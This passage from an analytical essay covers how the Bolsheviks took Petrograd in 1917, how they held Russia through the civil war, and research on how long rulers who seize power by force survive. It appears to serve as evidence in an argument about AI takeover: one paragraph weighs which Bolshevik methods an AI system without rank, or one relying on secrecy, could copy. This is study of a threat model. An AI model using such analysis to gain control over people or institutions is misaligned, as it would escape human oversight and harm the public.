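In most of these cases, the leader was alive and could make himself heard, loyal forces were close by, and the plotters came to doubt that they would win. But each of these features is missing or unclear in at least one case.

| Attempt | Leader the other side could rally to | Armed force nearby | Doubt among the plotters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1936 | The emperor, through his generals | Most of the army, in the end | Yes, whenever they met senior officers |
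| Germany, 1944 | Hitler, by telephone and radio | Remer's battalion, once it changed sides | Yes, after the news that Hitler was alive |
| Soviet Union, 1991 | Yeltsin, while Gorbachev was captive | A few soldiers and a large crowd | Yes, they cancelled the assault |
| Turkey, 2016 | Erdoğan, by video call | Police and loyal troops | Some soldiers surrendered to crowds |
| Benin, 2025 | Talon, but only in the evening | The president's guards, then Nigerian forces | Unclear |
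| Niger, 2026 | Nobody in public | The presidential guard and Africa Corps | Some surrendered, but others fought hard |

Niger is the clearest exception to the idea that the incumbent must be visible. Tchiani's guard fought for him even though he made no public appearance, and the Associated Press reported that his whereabouts were unclear during the fighting.

An incumbent can also survive a coup, speak publicly and still lose power. Bazoum posted a defiant message on social media the morning after his own guard seized him in 2023, but he couldn't give orders. Nkrumah had about 200 guards fighting for him in 1966, but he was thousands of miles away. A surviving leader seems to matter mainly when he is free to give orders and has armed people near enough to carry them out.

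Doubt among the plotters is harder to interpret, because people who are losing have good reason to doubt. It also doesn't always lead to failure. Ocran hesitated for three hours in Accra in 1966, and his side still won.

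## Petrograd, October 1917: how the Bolsheviks took the capital

In most of the failed coups, the incumbent had armed supporters close by. In October 1917 the Russian government had perhaps 150,000 soldiers garrisoned in and around its capital, Petrograd (today's St Petersburg), but almost none would fight for it. The Bolsheviks, Vladimir Lenin's revolutionary Marxist party, overthrew it in about a day. How small a group they were, and how much their size mattered, depends on when one starts the story, though the case is famous as a small group's seizure of a huge state.

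### The government, the Soviet and the garrison

Tsar Nicholas II fell in February 1917, after regiments in Petrograd joined a popular revolt one by one. A Provisional Government took over and kept Russia in the First World War. Its rival, the Petrograd Soviet, was a council elected by workers and soldiers, and it had more authority over the troops. In *The Petrograd Garrison and the Bolshevik Seizure of Power*, the historian Alexander Rabinowitch describes how the Soviet gained this authority. In Order Number One, the Soviet put elected soldiers' committees in charge of all weapons and told troops to disregard official orders that conflicted with its own. It also made the government promise not to disarm the troops who had joined the revolution or move them out of the city.

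The dates here follow the Julian calendar, which Russia still used. It ran thirteen days behind the Western calendar, so 25 October in Petrograd was 7 November in Paris.

The Bolsheviks worked harder than any other party to win over the garrison. Their soldiers' newspaper soon had a circulation of 50,000, half of it in Petrograd. In early July a machine-gun regiment that had orders to send men to the front started a rising, and other units with many Bolsheviks joined. At first hardly any troops would defend the government, but neutral regiments took its side after hearing that loyal forces were coming from the front and that Lenin was supposedly a German agent. The rising collapsed and Lenin went into hiding.

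The Kornilov affair rescued the Bolsheviks. In late August the army's commander-in-chief, General Lavr Kornilov, sent troops towards Petrograd, and Prime Minister Alexander Kerensky accused him of treason. To defend the capital, the government had to free imprisoned Bolsheviks and let their supporters have weapons. Kornilov's advance soon collapsed. But the soldiers knew that Kerensky had been negotiating with him beforehand, partly about restoring the officers' powers, and many concluded that both men had plotted against them.

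On 31 August a Bolshevik resolution won a majority in the Petrograd Soviet for the first time, according to the revolutionary and writer Victor Serge. Leon Trotsky became the Soviet's president in late September. On 25 September, a month before the Bolsheviks took the capital, the Soviet gave the government public notice that the workers and the garrison refused to support Kerensky's new cabinet, in a resolution quoted by the Marxist writer Tony Cliff.

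### The Military Revolutionary Committee

On 5 October Kerensky told the commander of the Petrograd military district, Polkovnikov, to prepare the garrison for transfer to the front. German forces were advancing along the Baltic, but Rabinowitch thinks the government mainly wanted an excuse to get rid of its most unruly units. The soldiers thought so too, and they did not want to die at the front.

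The Soviet responded by setting up the Military Revolutionary Committee. Trotsky's *History of the Russian Revolution* dates the vote to 9 October and the start of the committee's work to the 20th. Officially, the committee existed to defend the city and the revolution. Bolsheviks dominated it, but it also included anarchists and Left Socialist Revolutionaries, the radical wing of a large peasant party.

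At a conference on 18 October, delegates from the garrison's units said in turn whether their soldiers would join an uprising. Only a cavalry regiment and a military school were opposed, while a few smaller units were neutral or sided with the Soviet's more moderate national leadership, according to Marx's Theory of Revolutions (2020), a blog that summarises Trotsky's history. All the infantry regiments said they would join if the Soviet asked. The units also agreed almost unanimously to ignore orders that the Soviet had not countersigned. Another conference on 21 October pledged support to the committee, and even the Cossack regiments agreed.

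The committee then demanded that headquarters submit orders for its approval. When Polkovnikov refused, the committee told the garrison on 22 October that no order was valid without its signature.

Through the conferences, the regiments gained common knowledge of one another's intentions, which commanders in a coup usually lack. A soldier who refused to march on the Soviet could now expect most of the garrison to refuse as well, and any officer who wanted to defend the government knew that too.

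### From the printing press to the Winter Palace

The government struck first, at 5.30 a.m. on 24 October, when one of its commissars arrived at the Bolsheviks' printing plant with a detachment of military cadets. They smashed the printing plates and sealed the building. Two workers ran to Smolny, a former girls' school where the Soviet and the committee had their headquarters. The committee sent soldiers to reopen the plant, and the paper came out a few hours late. The committee also told every regiment that "the enemy of the people" had attacked during the night, and it presented almost everything it did that day as self-defence.

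In the afternoon the government raised most of the bridges over the Neva to cut the workers' districts off from the centre. Armed workers and soldiers went to the bridges and argued with or threatened the guards until they gave way. Sailors from the cruiser *Aurora* lowered one bridge themselves. At the Peter and Paul fortress, across the river from the Winter Palace, a battalion of bicycle troops that had helped put down the July rising was still undecided. Trotsky spoke to them at a meeting, and all but thirty voted for his resolution. Bicycle troops who had been guarding the Winter Palace, where the ministers met, then announced that they would no longer protect the government.

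One Bolshevik, Pestkovsky, received a paper appointing him commissar of the central telegraph station and asked how he was supposed to take the station. He was told that the regiment supplying its sentries already supported the committee. He needed two soldiers with rifles, who stood by the switchboard while he reached an agreement with the staff.

The main operation began at about 2 a.m. on the 25th. Army engineers occupied the Nikolaevsky railway station in under 15 minutes, and other detachments took the power station, the waterworks and the food stores. About forty sailors seized the State Bank, although a squad from a guards regiment was on the premises. At 7 a.m. a single company took the telephone exchange without a fight and cut most of the palace's lines.

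Kerensky left by car that morning to look for troops at the front. At about ten o'clock the committee announced that it had overthrown the government, although the ministers were still in the Winter Palace. Singh calls this kind of announcement "making a fact", though by then the claim was mostly true.

The palace took much longer to capture. The attackers promised to have it by noon, then by three, then by six. Their plan called for a ring of troops around the whole district, and Trotsky describes one leader arriving late because he had misread his instructions. The delay allowed some Cossacks, a company of a women's battalion and forty disabled veterans to join the cadets inside. But in the evening more defenders left than arrived. Most of the artillery cadets set out for home with four of the six guns, but a patrol disarmed them on the way, and the attackers aimed two of the guns at the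 palace. After hours of scattered shooting, the attackers got in and arrested the ministers at about 2 a.m. on the 26th.

### How many took part

| What is counted | Estimate | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Garrison, February 1917 | 215,000 to 300,000 in and around the city | Rabinowitch |
| Garrison, autumn 1917 | Perhaps 150,000 | Rabinowitch |
| Garrison, October 1917 | 200,000 in and around the city | Trotsky |
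| Garrison, October 1917 | About 60,000 | The American journalist John Reed |
| Insurgents on the night of 24–25 October | A few thousand armed workers, 2,000 to 3,000 sailors and about twenty infantry companies | Trotsky |
| Insurgents over the whole 24 hours | 25,000 to 30,000 at most | Trotsky |
| Defenders inside the palace | Hundreds | Trotsky |

Reed, who was in Petrograd at the time, gives a much lower troop figure than the other estimates, in a passage that Scroll.in has reprinted. But Rabinowitch notes that writers have never agreed on which troops to include, and the government kept moving units in and out of the city. Rabinowitch's own estimate also covers the surrounding towns.

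Trotsky admits that nobody counted the insurgents. His twenty companies are hard to convert into a headcount, because the regiments in Petrograd were training units whose companies could be several times their normal size. Even if all 30,000 insurgents had come from the garrison of 150,000, four-fifths of the garrison would have taken no part. The real share was higher, because many insurgents were workers or came from the fleet. About 5,000 sailors and soldiers arrived from the naval base at Kronstadt on the 25th alone.

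There is no good count of deaths. Historians usually estimate that five or six people died at the palace, and Trotsky mentions only a few casualties in the evening's shooting.

Trotsky's total is much larger than the force in most of the coups described so far. It is more than three times the number of soldiers on the plotters' side in Turkey in 2016, and about fifty times the size of the column that drove to Accra in 1966. October therefore isn't an example of a few hundred people taking a state, although a few hundred would have been enough at most of the sites.

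### Malaparte, Trotsky and Rabinowitch

In *Coup d'État: The Technique of Revolution* (1931), the Italian writer Curzio Malaparte argued that Trotsky had invented a method of seizing power that would work in almost any country, whatever its politics. A small trained force would ignore the ministries and seize the technical services that a modern state depends on, such as its power stations, railways and telephones. Malaparte claimed that the Bolsheviks would have succeeded just as well if the French statesman Raymond Poincaré had been in Kerensky's place.

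Malaparte's account explains the choice of targets rather well. The ministers were still at their table on the afternoon of the 25th, but without the telephone exchange, the stations and the bank they could do almost nothing. Trotsky himself says the committee could not have governed without these places. But Malaparte can't explain why two riflemen were enough to take the telegraph station, where the sentries would ordinarily have stopped them. The confusion at the palace is also hard to reconcile with a highly trained force, as is Kerensky's escape in an open car past armed workers who recognised something was wrong but didn't shoot.

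Trotsky called the idea of a self-sufficient insurrection absurd. He thought the contest began on 9 October with the dispute over the garrison, and that by the 25th only "mate in two moves" remained. Armed workers could walk into government buildings because the garrison "supported or at least did not hinder them". The memoirist Nikolai Sukhanov thought that 500 good soldiers could have captured Smolny and everyone in it on the 23rd. Trotsky replied that the government had nowhere to find them.

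Trotsky's account explains the ease of the seizure better than Malaparte's does, but he was not a neutral witness. He wrote in exile, when Stalin's historians were playing down both the garrison's role and his own. He also wanted to refute the charge that a handful of conspirators had stolen power. He may therefore have overstated how firmly the soldiers supported him. He mentions in passing that the regular units around the palace were listless. The committee also waited hours for the sailors from Kronstadt, and it is unlikely to have done so if it had 150,000 eager soldiers close by.

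Rabinowitch thinks only a fairly small share of the garrison's soldiers were politically active in September, and that most cared above all about staying away from the front. Any political loyalty they had was to the Soviet rather than to the Bolsheviks. He stresses that the party had broad support among workers, soldiers and sailors, but also that its leaders disagreed widely about how to use that support.

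In mid-September Lenin wrote to demand an immediate rising, and the Central Committee considered burning his letters. On 10 October it voted for an armed uprising, with two members opposed, but it did little to prepare one. On the 15th the party's committee in the capital heard reports from nineteen districts. Eight districts reported that the masses were ready to fight, six apparently reported that the mood was unclear, and five reported that people had no desire to come out. Several leaders wanted to wait until they could present an attack as a defence of the Soviet. On the 16th one of them, Nikolai Krylenko, suggested using the order to transfer the garrison for this purpose.

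Rabinowitch's *The Bolsheviks Come to Power* rejects the Soviet legend that the party's victory was inevitable. The divisions he describes help explain why the rising came so late and why it looked defensive until the last night. They may have saved the party, since an attack in September might well have been a disaster. According to Stalin, Lenin later admitted this. However, support in the factories and barracks doesn't by itself explain how the committee took the city in a night. Many supporters stayed at home, and nobody knows how many would have joined a real battle.

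Trotsky's and Rabinowitch's accounts are closer to each other than to Malaparte's. They agree that soldiers would follow the Soviet but not necessarily the party, and that the transfer order gave the Bolsheviks their opportunity. They differ mainly over whether most of the garrison had joined the revolution or simply didn't want to go to the front. The soldiers' motive hardly mattered to the outcome on 25 October, because soldiers with either motive would refuse to defend Kerensky.

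### Why July failed and October succeeded

In July, too, the Bolsheviks had thousands of armed supporters on the streets of Petrograd, and the government had almost nobody to protect it. But undecided regiments expected loyal troops to arrive from the front, so they moved towards the government because it seemed likely to win, as Singh would predict. In October the government again promised reinforcements, but few people believed it. Even the cadets in the palace said they would do their duty only if there was hope of help.

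Expectations had changed partly because the soldiers' wishes had changed. A government victory in October would have sent many of them to the front. They had little to gain from backing the government and a good deal to lose even if it won, so the Bolsheviks did not need much of a bluff to keep them in barracks.

October therefore supports part of the argument from coups. Relatively few people fought, and the state fell because most of its soldiers stood aside. But this took eight months of Bolshevik organising in the barracks, not a broadcast on the morning of the 25th. Meanwhile, the war discredited the government more than any newspaper could. The Bolsheviks could also give orders in the name of a recognised body, the Soviet.

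Most Bolshevik leaders held no military command, so outsiders can evidently gain authority over an army. That is relevant to an AI system without rank or comrades. But the Bolsheviks gained their authority largely in the open, through elections and public meetings. The government could see this happening and failed to stop it because it no longer controlled the troops it needed. An AI system that relied on secrecy could not copy much of this.

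### Pulkovo and Moscow

Kerensky went to Pskov, the headquarters of the Northern Front. He was still commander-in-chief of an army of millions, but the general in charge there, Vladimir Cheremisov, stopped him from gathering units. General Pyotr Krasnov agreed to march on the capital with about 700 Cossacks and twelve guns. Some other Cossacks came to join him but refused to fight or even stand guard. The soldiers on two troop trains elected a committee and resolved not to march on Petrograd.

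On 29 October about 830 cadets and their allies rose inside the city and seized the telephone exchange, but sailors stormed it the same afternoon. The next day some 5,000 defenders stopped Krasnov on the Pulkovo heights, just south of the capital. Kerensky escaped and never returned to power. His commissar for the Northern Front, Woytinsky, was arrested at Gatchina and guessed that he passed 200,000 armed men as he was driven back to Petrograd as a prisoner. His guess is unreliable as a count, but it suggests how hopeless the government's position looked to one of its own officials.

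Kerensky tried to retake Petrograd with a small force, counting on others to join it. The soldiers who had stood aside when he was overthrown did so again. This helped the Bolsheviks keep the capital, but they had to fight a civil war to keep the rest of the country.

Moscow was harder to take. Fighting began there on 25 October and lasted eight days, with pauses. The Bolsheviks had strong support in the garrison. Serge reports that 14,000 of the 17,000 soldiers who voted in an election that autumn chose them, and Trotsky puts their share at 90 per cent. Nikolai Muralov, a leader of the rising, said that his side outnumbered its opponents ten to one. He blamed the delay on poor leadership, undisciplined fighters and complete ignorance of street fighting. Trotsky added that the political leaders in Moscow had wavered, and that the city's workers and soldiers had less experience of revolt.

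Malaparte could take this as evidence that technique matters, since the side with overwhelming numbers nearly wasted its advantage. But Moscow is also evidence against the idea that one method could take any city. Moscow had not gone through Petrograd's two-week struggle over the transfer order, in which one regiment after another publicly refused to obey the government. Moscow had voted for the Bolsheviks, but that had not settled who would command the garrison. The Bolsheviks buried about 240 of their dead in mass graves beside the Kremlin wall.

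## Russia after October 1917: what it took to keep power

The Bolsheviks took Petrograd in about a day with, on Trotsky's estimate, at most 30,000 people, but keeping Russia took them more than three years and an army that eventually had about five million men on its rolls. Figes (1990), in *The Red Army and Mass Mobilization during the Russian Civil War 1918-1920*, writes that at first almost nobody expected them to last more than a few weeks, because they had no support in the countryside, where most Russians lived.

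### The Constituent Assembly

An election soon confirmed this. Liberals and socialists had agreed since February that a Constituent Assembly should settle how Russia would be governed. The Provisional Government postponed the vote until 25 November 1917, and by then the Bolsheviks had overthrown the government. (Dates from here on follow the Western calendar, which Russia adopted in February 1918.) According to Siegelbaum's *Constituent Assembly*, Lenin was unwilling to give up power but let the election go ahead.

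Lenin's *The Constituent Assembly Elections and the Dictatorship of the Proletariat* (1919; Marxists Internet Archive copy) analysed the returns from 54 of 79 constituencies. By his count, the Bolsheviks won 9.02 million votes, or 25 per cent, while the Socialist Revolutionaries (SRs), the Mensheviks (the Bolsheviks' more moderate Marxist rivals) and similar parties won 62 per cent. Fuller counts put the Bolshevik share slightly lower. The SRs won 370 of 707 seats and the Bolsheviks 175, according to Sumpf's *Russian Civil War* (2014).

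The Assembly met on 18 January 1918, chose an SR chairman and rejected the decrees the Bolsheviks had issued since October. Red Guards, the party's armed workers, prevented a second session and attacked the few thousand unarmed people who demonstrated for the Assembly in Petrograd and Moscow. The SRs had millions of voters, but like Kerensky they had no troops willing to protect them.

Lenin justified dissolving the Constituent Assembly by arguing that a republic of soviets was a higher form of democracy than a parliament. Bolsheviks also argued, in a text that Workers' Liberty has reprinted, that the election result was out of date. The Left SRs, who helped to dissolve the Assembly, had stood on the same lists as the SRs who opposed it, so peasants could not choose between them. That is a fair complaint about the SR majority, but the Bolsheviks and Left SRs could have outvoted the rest only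 if nearly half the SR deputies had been Left SRs, and far fewer were.

A quarter of the vote was still far more support than most coup plotters can count on, and it was concentrated in useful places. Lenin thought the Bolsheviks had won because they had the support of most workers and almost half the armed forces, and overwhelming superiority in Petrograd and Moscow.

### How one seizure became a civil war

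Sumpf dates the political start of the civil war to the dissolution of the Constituent Assembly, which set the Bolsheviks apart from every other party. He also suggests a second starting point, the peace treaty they signed with Germany at Brest-Litovsk on 3 March 1918. Russia gave up territory with 26 per cent of its pre-war population and 75 per cent of its coal and iron output. Many officers who might otherwise have tolerated a new government opposed the Bolsheviks.

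The largest early revolt came from the Czechoslovak Legion, about 30,000 men, many of them former prisoners of war, who were crossing Siberia to sail for France and fight Germany. In late May 1918 they turned on the Bolsheviks and seized cities along the Trans-Siberian Railway. Behind their lines, members of the dissolved Assembly set up a rival government at Samara, on the Volga. On 6 August its forces and the Czechoslovaks took Kazan, from which they could threaten Moscow, the new capital. The Red Army recaptured Kazan on 10 September.

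The Samara government merged with other anti-Bolshevik authorities, and in November Admiral Alexander Kolchak overthrew the combined government in a coup at Omsk. He found power much harder to keep than to seize. By early 1920 his army had collapsed, the Czechoslovaks had handed him over, and the Bolsheviks had shot him.

Kolchak was one of several leaders of the Whites, the mostly conservative armies that wanted to restore the old order, though not always the tsar. In the south, the Volunteer Army began with about 4,000 men, most of them officers, and grew under General Anton Denikin after it allied with Cossacks. General Nikolai Yudenich threatened Petrograd from the north-west. Sumpf's maximum figures for the White armies add up to 450,000 men, including 270,000 in the south and 150,000 under Kolchak and others in Siberia, although the armies did not all peak at once.

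Britain, France, the United States and Japan also sent troops, and Soviet accounts emphasized their role. But Mawdsley (2014), in *International Responses to the Russian Civil War (Russian Empire)*, an article in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-Online, calls the advance by Germany and its allies the most significant foreign intervention. These Central Powers pushed deep into Ukraine and installed a government there, while in 1918 the Allies occupied only remote ports. Mawdsley divides the war into two phases, before and after the Central Powers collapsed in November 1918.

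Finland broke away for good, and the Baltic states stayed independent until 1940. Ukrainian nationalists fought the Reds, the Whites and the allies of other nationalist factions. Peasants who resisted conscription and the seizure of their grain formed bands called Greens, after the woods they hid in. Historians estimate that two to three million people took part in these revolts, which would make the Greens far more numerous than the Whites, though much less organised. In Tambov province the Red Army eventually sent 130,000 soldiers against about 30,000 rebels.

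### Five million soldiers and far fewer fighters

The old imperial army had disintegrated by early 1918, so the Bolsheviks began building a new one from volunteers. Many signed up to get a gun and a uniform and then went home. Conscription began at the end of May. Figes gives the army's growth as follows.

| Date | Men on the army's rolls | Active fighters |
|---|---|---|
| May 1918 | 306,000 | – |
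| January 1919 | 800,000 | – |
| Spring 1919 | 1.8 million | 383,000 |
| January 1920 | 3 million | – |
| August 1920 | 4.9 million | 495,000 |
| October 1920 | Nearly 5.5 million | 700,000 at most |

The Red Army's rolls included trainees, the sick, labour units and men who had already left. Units hid their losses to keep drawing rations, and the army counted many recaptured deserters twice. Even in October 1920, no more than 500,000 of its fighters were properly armed.

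The authorities registered 2.6 million deserters between June 1919 and June 1920, while the army grew by 2.7 million. Figes puts the total for the whole war at 3.7 million, plus perhaps another million unregistered. Most did not join the enemy. Many had merely failed to report on time, and others went home for the harvest or to find food or a winter coat. When the Moscow military authorities surveyed deserters, 44 per cent said they had left because their unit was near their village.

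There were too many deserters to punish severely. In the last seven months of 1919, courts sentenced 612 to death, or about one for every 2,500 the authorities registered.

Civilians made up 91 per cent of the civil war's dead and wounded, according to a Soviet estimate that Figes cites. Typhus and other diseases killed more people than battle did. Armies on all sides murdered civilians, and about 150,000 Jews were killed, assaulted or robbed in pogroms between 1918 and 1920. Estimates of total casualties run from about 7 million to 12 million. They are rough because few authorities kept records, and they depend partly on whether they include the famine that began in 1921, as the fighting was ending.

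### How the Bolsheviks survived

The standard explanation of the Bolshevik victory starts with geography. World History Encyclopedia's *Russian Civil War* attributes the victory to the Bolsheviks' larger population and to their position in the centre, where they kept an industrial base and could move troops by rail, while the Whites fought from the edges.

Figes agrees that the population of central Russia was decisive, but his evidence suggests that the railways and factories were less of an advantage. Transport nearly stopped for lack of fuel. In the winter of 1918–19, reserves from the rear met less than 30 per cent of the demand for reinforcements on three main fronts, and most units formed at the front. The main arsenal, at Tula, was making 20 million cartridges a month in May 1919, when the army was firing 70 to 90 million. The Bolsheviks had also inherited the tsar's stocks, but these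 ran out that year. They might well have lost without Tula, but even with it they were close to what their commander-in-chief called a catastrophe.

#### Conscripts

A large population helps an army only if people report for duty. In the summer of 1918 the Bolsheviks expected 275,000 recruits from the areas near the fighting, but only 40,000 appeared in the first two months. Few villages had anyone who could list the eligible men, let alone make them serve. Workers in Moscow and Petrograd were much more willing to enlist, partly because they were hungry and unemployed.

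Results improved as the party extended its administration into the countryside, but Figes thinks the peasants' fear of the Whites mattered more. The peasants had taken over the landowners' estates since 1917, and many White officers came from landowning families. In the summer of 1919 Denikin was advancing on Moscow, and some Red divisions in the south had lost 80 to 90 per cent of their men. Deserters then came back in such numbers that the army ran short of rifles. In July and August, 393,000 gave themselves up, although peasants usually left the army at harvest time.

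In the coups Singh studied, officers move towards the side they expect to win. These peasants did almost the opposite, returning to a losing army because they feared what would happen if it lost. An amnesty in June had also made it safer to return, so fear of the Whites can't fully explain why they went back.

Sumpf gives the government more credit. In his account, it brought back nearly 380,000 men by July 1919 by pressuring deserters' families, promoting capable peasants and supporting soldiers' wives. Figes argues that punishing villages usually backfired and strengthened the Greens. Both may be partly right, since conditions varied widely. Mametyev (2023), in *Desertion from the Red Army's ranks as a form of social protest*, found that people on the Lower Volga were reluctant to serve but generally not hostile to the Bolsheviks. The historian Posadsky warns against generalising from such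 local cases.

#### Officers, police and grain

In early summer 1918 the Red Army was short 55,000 officers. Its head, Trotsky, filled the gap with former sergeants and with officers of the imperial army, about 50,000 of them by Sumpf's count. Political commissars supervised them. Many Bolsheviks expected treason, but in just over three months of 1919 the army recorded 60 cases of former tsarist officers deserting to the enemy, against 373 among its other officers. These are raw counts, and the second group may have been larger. Still, the new rulers could evidently get skilled work from people who had no reason to support them.

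The Bolsheviks founded the Cheka, their political police, in December 1917. It arrested opponents, ran its own tribunals and, from the end of August 1918, carried out mass executions in what the Bolsheviks called the Red Terror. How much it helped them keep power is hard to measure, because nobody can count the risings it prevented. The clearest example comes from early 1921, when sailors at the Kronstadt naval base, who had helped to take Petrograd in 1917, mutinied in support of the city's striking workers. The Cheka arrested the workers' leaders, which cut the sailors off from their allies in the city. The army still took ten days to capture the base and suffered heavy losses.

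Armed detachments also seized grain to feed the cities and the army. This was probably the least efficient of the party's methods. The 1918 campaign met only about 10 per cent of its targets, and many army units fed themselves by taking food from local people. Requisitioning also caused many of the revolts that the army had to suppress. But the Bolsheviks had little to offer peasants in exchange for grain, because money was losing its value and the factories were making few goods. In 1921 Lenin replaced requisitioning with a lighter tax.

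#### Divided opponents

The Bolsheviks' enemies rarely helped one another. Kolchak came to power by overthrowing socialists who were also fighting the Bolsheviks, and Denikin did not recognise his authority until June 1919. The Whites wanted to keep the empire together, which made it hard to work with Ukrainians or Finns. In Ukraine the anarchist Nestor Makhno attacked Denikin's rear and sometimes fought alongside the Red Army, which later defeated Makhno.

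Sumpf sees the Whites' lack of a common ideology, undisputed leader or clear plan for the country as their main weakness. Figes considers their opposition to the peasants' land gains more important than anything else, and he criticises military historians, including Mawdsley in an earlier book, for overlooking the return of the deserters. These explanations overlap. A White leader who promised peasants the land might have found recruits, but he would also have lost some of his officers.

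### What the numbers prove

| | Taking Petrograd | Keeping Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About a day | More than three years |
| Bolshevik side | 30,000 at most | Nearly 5.5 million on the rolls; 700,000 fighters at most |
| Armed opponents | Hundreds in the palace | Up to 450,000 Whites, two to three million peasant rebels, and foreign troops |
| Deaths | Perhaps five or six at the palace | Millions, mostly civilians |

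On these figures, keeping Russia took about 180 times as many people as taking its capital, or 23 times as many counting only fighters. Both ratios probably overstate the difference, because they use the army's peak size in October 1920. By then it had been fighting Poland, and most of the Whites had already lost. In the more dangerous spring of 1919 it had 383,000 fighters, about thirteen times Trotsky's figure for the insurgents. Some of the later fighting was also for conquest rather than survival, as when the Red Army overthrew an independent Georgia in 1921.

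Holding the capital helped the Bolsheviks raise an army of millions, which they could hardly have done from hiding. Someone who believes that few forces suffice could therefore argue that the 30,000 people who took the capital were enough, because it gave them the arsenals, the officers and the authority to conscript everyone else. But the capital did not give them a working army or an administration that reached the villages. As late as 1919, only 28 per cent of rural districts in European Russia had a military committee. The Bolsheviks also began with some nine million voters and gained from events they did not control, such as Germany's defeat in the west. A small group with no such following might hold the same buildings but get no recruits when it called men up.

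Few of the millions of soldiers in the civil war actually fought, so the size of the armies does not show that October was almost irrelevant to who would rule. Figes notes that each side rarely had more than 100,000 men on a given front, and that the share of the population in active units was about the same as in the English civil wars of the 1640s. He also thinks the Red Army had to outnumber the Whites by at least four to one because its conscripts were so badly trained and supplied. That ratio presumably counts everyone in uniform, since in spring 1919 the Reds had fewer active fighters than the Whites' combined maximum strength. A better-organised government might have survived with a much smaller army. In December 1919 a member of one front's military council told Lenin that a million well-fed men would be worth more than three million half-starved ones.

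Russia was not a typical case, because most coups are not followed by civil war. Ghana's plotters in 1966 kept the army, the police and the civil service, and left most people's property alone. The Bolsheviks took over during a lost world war, while the old army was falling apart and parts of the empire were trying to leave. They then shut down an elected assembly, gave up territory holding a quarter of the population and set out to abolish private property. Sumpf thinks the civil war would probably not have broken out without the military disaster that came before it. The Bolsheviks' aims must have made it worse, because the people they meant to dispossess had little to lose by fighting.

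## Evidence on survival: what makes seized power last or collapse

Most rulers who take power by coup never face a civil war like Russia's. Their fellow officers are a greater danger, because they have the same weapons and much the same access to the palace as the rulers had before their own coups. Powell and Thyne's seven-day rule covers too short a period to measure this danger, so evidence on whether seized power lasts has to come from studies that follow rulers for years.

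### How long rulers and regimes last

Zhu (2024), in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, compared leaders who took power in a coup with leaders who unlawfully stayed in office past the end of their term. Coup leaders averaged 5.6 years in power, compared with about 11 for those who overstayed. After allowing for income, economic growth, political violence and other factors, Zhu found that a coup leader was 2.23 times as likely to be forced out at any given time as a leader who had overstayed.

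The coup itself may explain little of this gap. A president who overstays has already survived a full term and often controls the courts and a party, whereas a coup leader takes over a country whose government has just fallen. Zhu also coded the overstays personally, using a new definition that other scholars have yet to check.

A junta can outlast its leader, so Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, recorded the fall of leaders and the fall of regimes separately for 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. In their data, a regime lasts as long as the same basic rules determine who can belong to the ruling group. They call a regime military if other officers can restrain the leader, as in Brazil from 1964 to 1985. They call it personalist if one man controls policy and appointments, even if he is a soldier like Uganda's Idi Amin.

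The median autocratic regime lasted 14 years, but the median for military and personalist regimes was eight. Each year, 16 to 20 per cent of the leaders of military regimes lost office, depending on the dataset. If that rate stayed constant, half of them would be gone within three to four years. About 13 per cent of military regimes ended each year, compared with 2 per cent of monarchies.

Long periods of army rule can hide this turnover. Current or former officers governed Bolivia from 1964 to 1979, but Geddes and colleagues count three regimes in that time. General Barrientos led an alliance of soldiers and civilians until his death in 1969. A junta of senior commanders then took over, and in 1971 Colonel Banzer replaced it with his personal rule.

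Many military regimes also end because the officers decide to give up power. The figures below come from *Military Rule*, a 2014 review by Geddes, Frantz and Wright.

| Type of regime | Fell by force | Gave way to democracy | Outgoing rulers ran in the transitional election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 43% | 62% | 19% |
| Dominant party | 64% | Under 45% | 83% |
| Personalist | Over 90% | 36% | 78% |

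(Their other article puts the share of personalist regimes that fell by force at over 80 per cent.)

Officers often care more about keeping the army united than about staying in government, so if a large enough faction wants to return to barracks, the others may go too. Geddes compares their bargaining to the battle of the sexes, the game Singh uses for coups. Personalist rulers have less to return to, and in the 2014 data, 69 per cent of them faced exile, prison or death after losing power, compared with 37 per cent of leaders of dominant-party regimes.

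These descriptive figures don't show that taking power by force shortens a government's life, because the conditions that make coups likely, such as poverty and a divided army, may also make a country hard for anyone to govern.

### Counter-coups

Koga (2013), in *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, reproduces a count by the political scientist Milan Svolik of 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 (68 per cent), popular uprisings 32, transitions to democracy 30, assassins 20 and foreign intervention 16. The count shows that insiders were the main threat. It doesn't measure the risk of a counter-coup, because it includes dictators however they came to power and leaves out those who died in office or handed over normally.

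According to Geddes and colleagues, the first leader of a junta needs the other officers' continued cooperation because any officer who commands a few hundred troops could oust him. This complicates the argument from coups, because if a few hundred soldiers are enough to seize a state, the new ruler is vulnerable to a force of the same size.

In *The Rise Predicts the Fall*, Sudduth and Bell (2018) studied how leaders of non-democratic states entered and left office. They found that leaders who had overthrown a whole regime by force were three to five times less likely to be forced out than those who emerged from an irregular reshuffle inside the ruling group. They think a forcible takeover shows possible challengers that the new leader has strong and loyal supporters. Because everyone sees the victory at once, it can also affect what rivals expect of each other, much as a broadcast does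 during a coup.

This protection fades as alliances change, and it does little against assassins or against rivals in the leader's circle. The category also combines major coups with rebellions and popular uprisings, whose winners usually have many more supporters. A battalion that won by bluffing may get less protection, especially once other officers learn how few people backed it.

### Sharing office with fellow plotters

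A leader can try to keep other officers loyal by giving them ministries, money and a say in policy, but they may doubt that he will keep such promises once he feels secure. Geddes and colleagues say he can make the promises more believable by retiring from active service, which reduces his control over the other officers' careers, and by letting them run the security services. In Chile, Augusto Pinochet instead stayed on active duty and controlled army promotions for 16 years. Within a few years, the army was highly loyal to him.

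The other officers also have to promise that nobody under them will attempt a coup. Generals can credibly promise this only if their subordinates obey them. In an army divided by ethnic or personal rivalries, subordinates may not obey, so the leader has to win over more people, perhaps by creating a larger ruling council. He can also build a civilian party to make himself less dependent on the army.

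About 60 per cent of dictators who seized power by force later founded a party or allied with an existing one. Among regimes established by military leaders, those whose leaders later created a party lasted on average three times as long as those without one. This comparison overstates the effect of having a party, because a junta that falls after three months never has time to found one. Rulers who are already secure may also find it easier to recruit party members.

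### Purging rivals while they cannot coordinate

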